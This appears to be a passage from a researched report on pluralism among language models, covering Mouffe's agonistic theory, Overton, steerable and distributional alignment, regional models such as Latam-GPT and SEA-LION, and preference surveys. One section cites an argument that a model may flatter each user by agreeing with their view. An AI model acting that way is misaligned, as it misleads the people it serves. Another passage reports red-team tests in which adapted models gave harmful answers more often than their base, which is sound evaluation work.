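We can learn little about cultures from this test. A random split gives every copy much the same mixture of subjects, authors and assumptions, so the copies differ mainly in which passages they were trained on. Models built for Nigerian and American users would differ more systematically, including in what they treat as a good answer. The test also scores the copies on how well they predict one body of English text, so a minority view that is rare in that text could disappear with little effect on the score.

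In a variation that came closer to having separate communities, the researchers trained one copy on each of two English text collections and tested each copy on the kind of text it was trained on. From the start, this pair did better than a single model trained and tested on both collections. That supports specialisation, but two collections of English text are a weak substitute for two cultures. Pooling and shuffling the output of culturally different models might even erase their differences.

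### The case for open disagreement

The arguments so far treat diversity as a way to get better answers. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe gives a reason to want diversity on questions that have no agreed answer. Philosophers such as John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas hoped that free and equal citizens could reason their way to agreement on basic principles. Mouffe thinks that every such agreement excludes somebody, and that calling it neutral hides the exclusion.

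Mouffe's alternative, agonistic pluralism, lets the conflict continue but limits how people pursue it. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe distinguishes an enemy, whom people want to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas they oppose but whose right to defend those ideas they accept.

Buyl and colleagues apply this theory to language models. They argue that ideological differences between models could be healthy, and that regulators should focus on preventing a few models from dominating. They think requiring every model to be neutral would be riskier, because a government could abuse the power to decide what counts as neutral.

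This is a reason to prefer the divided market to the balanced one. Presenting both views of family duty still involves choices about how to describe them, which arguments to include and whether to mention a third view. If those choices are the same in every model, nobody challenges them.

But a contest requires people to hear their opponents. If everyone who believes X uses a model that gives X, and everyone who believes Y uses one that gives Y, total diversity is 2, but nobody has to answer an objection. Mouffe also accepts limits to pluralism and would exclude those who reject the basis of pluralist democracy. Her theory doesn't settle who should apply that limit to a model used in a hundred countries.

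### Perhaps the models agree because they are right

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns about the effects of similar output but accepts that similarity isn't a problem in itself. For example, nobody needs a model that defends slavery for the sake of variety. Similarity becomes a problem when people use models on a large scale, when the models influence which subjects seem important, and when a few companies control them.

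Agreement among models is stronger evidence when they reach their answers independently. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all three say yes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the advisers judged independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or a probability of about 93%. If two of them copied the third, the probability is still 70%. Language models are somewhere in between, and because they share mistakes, users should probably give their agreement considerably less weight than independent agreement.

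On moral questions, we can check agreement among models against how much people disagree. Chinese and American models both lean toward American answers, but humanity as a whole does not agree on those answers. They could still be better, though anyone who thinks so has to argue for them, because agreement among models with similar training adds very little evidence.

### Could one balanced model be enough?

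The balanced market shows that one model could in principle offer every view. The difficulty is that a model can "give both views" in several ways. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) distinguishes three forms of pluralism, which would work like this in the example:

| Form | What the model does | What someone who asks once gets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Covers the range of reasonable answers | Both X and Y |
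| Steerable | Adapts to the user's stated attributes | The view that fits those attributes |
| Distributional | Matches how common each view is in a population | X or Y, with equal probability |

Over many users, all three could produce equal numbers of X and Y and so be equally diverse in total, but only the Overton form reliably shows each person the view they don't already hold.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model may cover every view across its users and still flatter each person by agreeing with them. If it tells supporters of X that X is right and supporters of Y that Y is right, its pooled answers look balanced.

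If everyone depends on one model, a single update or government order could also remove a viewpoint for all of them at once. Tests of the model's current answers cannot detect this risk. Ten balanced models from ten independent companies would carry less of it, so the number of separate owners matters even when the models' views are identical.

### People still have other sources

Most people learn what they owe their parents from their families, long before they ask a chatbot. If everyone in the uniform market hears Y at home, Y's absence from models may do little harm. This is probably the best objection about values, and it is a reason not to equate the diversity of models with the diversity of a society.

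This argument is less convincing for subjects that people know mainly from reading, because other sources can repeat models' output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article from its list. Software that detects AI text would not flag the article, because a person wrote it, but the choice of films came from the model. Shared search results can have the same effect, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

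Other sources also help only if people look for them. In Peterson's simulation, people seek out rare knowledge when they can see its value, but a user who has never come across a view has no particular reason to search for it.

### Diversity among censored models

A market could be divided because one government forbids Y and another forbids X. The formula would give the same total of 2 as it would if developers had chosen their positions freely, so a high score does not justify the censorship.

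The obvious correction is to calculate diversity separately for each group of people, counting only the models they can use. Someone who can use both countries' models has a total of 2, while someone who can use only one country's models has 1. By this measure, a new censored model may add diversity for foreigners but none for the people living under the censor.

A foreign reader who asks a Chinese and an American model about Taiwan will at least learn that there is a dispute, and each answer may include facts that the other leaves out. But Mouffe's argument offers little support for such a market. She wants opponents to accept each other's right to speak, and a government that forbids a view denies that right to everyone who holds it.

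## Can local models or pluralistic training widen the range of views?

Local models and pluralistic training can both widen the range of views, but the evidence for pluralistic training is stronger. Researchers have rarely tested the values of local models carefully, and these models often do worse than larger American ones on local knowledge. Training a model to offer more views has produced clear gains in experiments, although language models did much of the judging.

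### Who pays for regional models

A developer can train a regional model from scratch or adapt an existing one, which is much cheaper. These are some of the better-known examples:

| Model | Region | Main backer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT | Latin America | CAF, a regional development bank | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B |
| SEA-LION v3 | Southeast Asia | Singapore's National Research Foundation | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B |
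| Jais 30B | Arab world | G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company | From scratch |
| Teuken | Europe | German government | From scratch |
| Apertus | Switzerland | Swiss public universities | From scratch |

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates Latam-GPT. According to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries supported the project, which aims to reduce cultural bias and the region's dependence on American and Chinese technology. Euronews (2026) reports that the project has $550,000 in funding, a very small budget for a model of this size.

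African and Indian projects are harder to assess. SpaceDaily mentions UlizaLlama, a Kenyan model with the much narrower purpose of providing health services to Swahili-speaking expectant mothers. India's BharatGen initiative emphasises training on Indian data.

### What an adapted model keeps

Developers usually adapt a model by continuing its pretraining on regional text and then fine-tuning it on example answers. They start from the original model's weights, so any tendency that the new text doesn't counteract is likely to remain.

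The new text is also small compared with the original training data. In *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B*, AI Singapore reports further training on about 200 billion tokens in 11 languages, including Thai, Tamil and English. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the addition is about 1.3% of the original amount. Text added late in training can have a large influence, as the experiment with Chinese state news and Llama 2 showed, but mainly on the subjects it covers. Latam-GPT's sources include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and Colombian school textbooks, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. These could teach a model a lot about law and history, but they probably contain little advice about whether to take a job far from ageing parents, so Llama's default on that question might well remain.

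The version of a model that developers start from also matters. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* explains that Latam-GPT's developers started from Llama's base model and did their own fine-tuning. They therefore didn't inherit the influence of the examples and ratings that Meta used to shape its own assistant. Developers who start from a finished assistant do inherit this kind of influence, as do those who fine-tune on answers written by an American model.

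Training a model from scratch doesn't guarantee different cultural defaults either. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models trained only on Arabic text still showed Western biases. Plenty of Arabic text is about Western subjects or translated from English.

### Do regional models know more about their region?

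Chae and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 or earlier on 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per country, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table compares local models with a foreign model of a similar class and with GPT-4o.

| Questions about | Local model | Similar foreign model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Typhoon: 46% | Llama 3 8B, its base: 47% | 73% |
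| Norway | Nordic-Llama: 61% | Llama 3 8B, its base: 62% | 95% |
| South Korea | Exaone: 45% | Qwen2-7B: 43% | 88% |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX: 72% | Mistral-123B: 57% | 88% |

GPT-4o won all four comparisons, but it is far larger than most of the other models. The two models that Korean companies trained mainly on Korean text did better than foreign models of similar size, and HyperClovaX's lead was clear. The two models adapted from Llama did no better than Llama itself. The test was slightly unfair to Nordic-Llama, because a Swedish institute made it for the Nordic languages in general and the study asked only about Norway. Among the countries tested outside the United States, only China had a home-grown model that beat GPT-4o.

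Adaptation made Typhoon, the Thai model, more fluent. Native speakers rated its Thai answers 3 out of 5 for fluency and Llama's 1, but they rated it slightly lower than Llama for fit with Thai norms (3.0 against 3.5). HyperClovaX scored higher than GPT-4o on cultural fit when continuing a Korean novel (4.7 against 4.3), but lower when answering questions. Only 15 people rated answers across all six languages, so these scores are rough.

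Adaptation also made models less safe. Chae and colleagues sent each model 750 requests designed to trick it into giving harmful answers. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 15.6% of them, and the two models adapted from it did so two to three times as often. Fine-tuning for a new purpose can weaken earlier safety training unless developers repeat that training.

Newer Latin American results also show little advantage for local models. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, used Wikipedia articles to generate more than 23,000 questions about 20 Latin American countries. On the Spanish questions, the Chilean model PatagonIA scored 82.0%, compared with 83.9% for the French company Mistral's medium model and 85.4% for its large one. In their figures, PatagonIA scored half a point higher than GPT-4.1-mini, which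 got 81.5%, although they write that PatagonIA didn't outperform it.

Every model did better on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America. PatagonIA's gap was 4.9 points, compared with only 2.2 for Mistral's large model. A model with a regional label can therefore still have the usual imbalance.

Evidence on regional models is limited, partly because few strong open models have been adapted to a language other than English, so *The Masked Advantage* could include only a small number. Karmim and colleagues had no scores yet for Latam-GPT. Its developers released it on 1 June 2026 without benchmark results, which prompted one researcher to run the independent comparison described in *Local Knowledge at a Price*.

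### Are their values closer?

The best evidence that regional models add different views, and not only more cultural knowledge, comes from the study of political figures by Buyl and colleagues. On their map, Teuken's answers in French and Spanish were clear outliers at the progressive end, opposite Jais and the Saudi model Silma. Teuken's developers had explicitly designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do.

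These three models widened the range of views in that study. Silma did so even though its developer had adapted it from Google's Gemma, so an adapted model doesn't have to keep its base model's politics. The three models differed from American ones, but the study doesn't show that their views were close to those of local people, because Buyl and colleagues didn't compare them with surveys of Arabs or Europeans. Each model also rated its own descriptions, and small models such as Teuken and Silma might make odd judgements because they are less capable.

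In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared models, including regional ones, with more than 150 participants in each of four countries: China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Telling a model to answer as a member of the culture brought it closer to the participants' values. But a random subset of participants represented the full group much better than any model did, including regional and specially fine-tuned ones.

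### Three ways for one model to be pluralistic

Instead of building more models, developers can make each one present more views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this. An Overton pluralistic model covers the range of reasonable answers, a steerable one adopts a stated perspective, and a distributional one matches how common each view is in a population. The first is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

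Suppose someone asks whether grown children must support their parents in old age. In an invented country, 60% of people say "always", 30% say "only if they can afford it" and 10% say "no, it's a free choice".

| Form | What the model answers |
|---|---|
| Overton | Explains all three views and the reasons people give for them |
| Steerable | Asked for a Confucian view, explains why support is a duty; asked for a libertarian view, explains why it should be voluntary |
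| Distributional | Says "always" in about 60 of 100 conversations, "only if they can afford it" in 30 and "a free choice" in 10 |

Each form of pluralism requires someone to make a judgment. For an Overton answer, they must decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Sorensen and colleagues include answers with suggestive but inconclusive evidence and answers that "significant swaths" of the population would agree with. A view with 10% support would be left out if a developer required 15%, but included if the requirement were 5%. Too low a threshold creates false balance by making a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. The model could state how much support each view has, but Sorensen and colleagues note that models are bad at this.

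A steerable model needs a list of permitted perspectives, and broad labels such as "Asian" encourage stereotypes. Steering also helps only users who ask for a perspective, unless the developer guesses theirs. For a distributional model, someone must choose the population it should represent, which is hard when one chatbot serves users worldwide. For many open-ended questions, nobody knows how common each answer is.

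The distributional form suits simulated opinion polls much better than personal advice. Someone asking about their own parents gains little from a one-in-ten chance of hearing a less common view. An Overton answer, which presents the range of reasonable views, would serve them better, and this form is probably the easiest to add to existing assistants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that ordinary training is compatible with the Overton form, because longer answers already tend to mention a few perspectives.

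An earlier system for producing such answers, Modular Pluralism, uses several models that each represent a community, and another model that merges their comments into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives without a separate summariser.

### Asking 15,000 people

All of these forms require information about what people want. Developers usually collect it by showing people several answers to a request and asking which they prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly from Meta, found a basic flaw in this method. If a model writes four answers that all start from the user's career, a rater who would have preferred one based on family duty has no way to show it.

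To measure how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each participant 20 of them in a local language. For each request, participants chose between a standard Llama answer and three prepared answers. In most cases, two of the prepared answers leaned toward opposite ends of a scale of values and the third was balanced. The main scales ran from traditional to secular values, and from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

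The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely. GPT-4o rated these answers on the same scales. When tested on the prepared answers, its ratings matched human labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores were in the area the models covered. In every country, including the United States, a substantial number of people preferred answers from each of the other corners.

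The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch somewhat. It excludes every case where a participant preferred Llama's standard answer, and some of those people may have been satisfied with what models already offer. It also compares what people chose from a short list with what models wrote without one. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values, so the English figure doesn't describe every user's experience.

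### Better choices produce better training

To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four answers at once and told it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. The instruction didn't name any of these values, so the models could already express them but did so less often by default.

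The researchers then used the answers to train two Llama models toward each end of the two scales. A judge compared each trained model with the original and decided which better expressed the intended value, so a score of 50% would mean that training had made no difference. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers scored close to 50%, while those trained on the more varied sets scored about 70–90%. One model asked for variety produced much better training material than 21 models answering independently, as one would expect if the 21 share a default.

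This is strong evidence that the choice of answers limits what a model can learn. It is weaker evidence that the trained models would please people with traditional values, because the same GPT-4o judge chose the preferred answers for training and scored the results. The experiment also trained each model toward one value at a time, so it shows that developers can steer a model but doesn't test whether one model can serve everyone at once.

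The team used the new method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM, an earlier collection known for its varied participants. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same answers. None of the five countries is in Africa, the Arab world or East Asia.

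A preference can also be hard to interpret. Yao and colleagues studied PRISM conversations about values and controversial subjects. Participants cited agreement with an answer's values as a reason for choosing it in only 11.4% of their comments, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. The 11.4% is probably an underestimate, because some people may call an answer helpful when it shares their assumptions. Even so, a developer who trains on choices alone could easily mistake good writing for shared values. Asking people to explain their choices helps, and Community Alignment includes explanations for 44% of its comparisons.

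Yao and colleagues asked participants to rank the values behind each answer they wrote and to complete a general values questionnaire. The questionnaire predicted the order of a person's priorities in concrete situations only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but well below it in questions about personal life choices. A model trained to match a country's questionnaire scores might therefore still give advice that few people there would give.

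### Whose culture does the model learn?

Many projects save money by having a model play the part of people from a culture and then training on its answers. A persona has only a small effect on a model's values in moral surveys, and Yao and colleagues found that the simulated people differed from one another less than real participants did. The simulated people resembled adults aged 18–44 more than older adults in nearly every culture, and in Singapore they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

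The simulations were also closer to what participants thought their community valued than to the participants' own values. People's beliefs about their own society can be out of date or based on its most visible customs. A model trained on these simulations could enforce a norm that most people have privately abandoned.

National averages create a similar problem even when the data come from real people. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a country, and 80% of its members think the youngest child should live with the parents, a view shared by only 5% of everyone else. The national share is

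0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%.

A model that matched the country perfectly would give this view in one conversation out of eight, even when talking with members of the minority, four-fifths of whom hold it. In Yao and colleagues' data, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306 on their measure, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. So replacing a global default with a national one would still leave out much of the variety.

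### When a government defines the culture

Governments can also cite cultural alignment as a respectable reason to ask for political control of models. Chinese law already requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and other governments can seek similar terms in contracts.

Semafor reported that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The chatbot would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The chairman of G42, OpenAI's partner in the project and the company behind Jais, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

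This is one unnamed person's account of what a government hoped for, and it doesn't show what the finished product does. OpenAI would still offer its global version in the UAE, with limits on content that local law prohibits. OpenAI and the UAE have since grown closer. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports a series of agreements signed in November, after Abu Dhabi's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

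OpenAI set out its rules on localisation in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the day Semafor's article appeared. Under these rules, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI also promises to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons, and why. These commitments are useful, because people who know that something was left out can look for it elsewhere. But they cover products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and the UAE version is for government use. OpenAI's broader rules for all deployments forbid uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation, and it isn't obvious that merely favouring a monarchy would break them.

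Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because dissidents can run and modify open models on their own devices. Open models would protect people who know they need an alternative, but would do less for a civil servant or a pupil who uses the model the government supplies.

The same request to "respect local values" can come from a community that a foreign model misrepresents or from a ruler who wants fewer critics. One way to tell which is to look at whom the developer consulted. Yao and colleagues asked individual residents and kept each person's answers, including conflicting ones. A developer that relies on a ministry to define a culture has no such record of disagreement.

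### The case for building them anyway

Advocates of regional models can accept most of these test results. Chae and colleagues conclude that such projects matter for languages with little text online, which general models may handle badly or not at all. Thai speakers benefit from Typhoon's improved fluency in Thai, even without better answers about Thai history. A project with $550,000 shouldn't be expected to match the largest companies, and later projects can use the skills and data it creates. Brookings argues that Latin American sovereignty in AI depends on the political will to keep investing, and cites Switzerland's model as proof that independence is possible.

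Negru and colleagues found that changing the language of the question generally made no significant difference to the values in models' answers, and concluded that models adapt poorly to users abroad. If so, translating an American assistant won't be enough to adapt it to them. Other studies have found that language has a larger effect, though rarely one large enough to remove a model's lean.

Ownership is probably the strongest argument for local models. A local institution that holds its own copy of a model can keep using it after a foreign company changes or withdraws its product. This is true even of an adapted model, though SEA-LION v3 is still subject to Meta's licence. Outsiders can also check open models such as Latam-GPT for political interference, which is much harder with a closed system that a government has commissioned.

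How much a local model widens the range of views depends on how many people use it. Suppose every global model gives only view X about family duty, and a local model gives only view Y. If the local model has 2% of a country's users, Hill-Shannon diversity there rises from 1 to just

exp(−0.98 × ln 0.98 − 0.02 × ln 0.02) ≈ 1.1.

With 30% of users, it would be about 1.8. If the global models began giving both views equally, it would reach 2 without any local model. A weak regional model may not attract 30% of users by choice. A government could reach that share faster by putting the model in every school and public office, but an official line would also do the most damage there.
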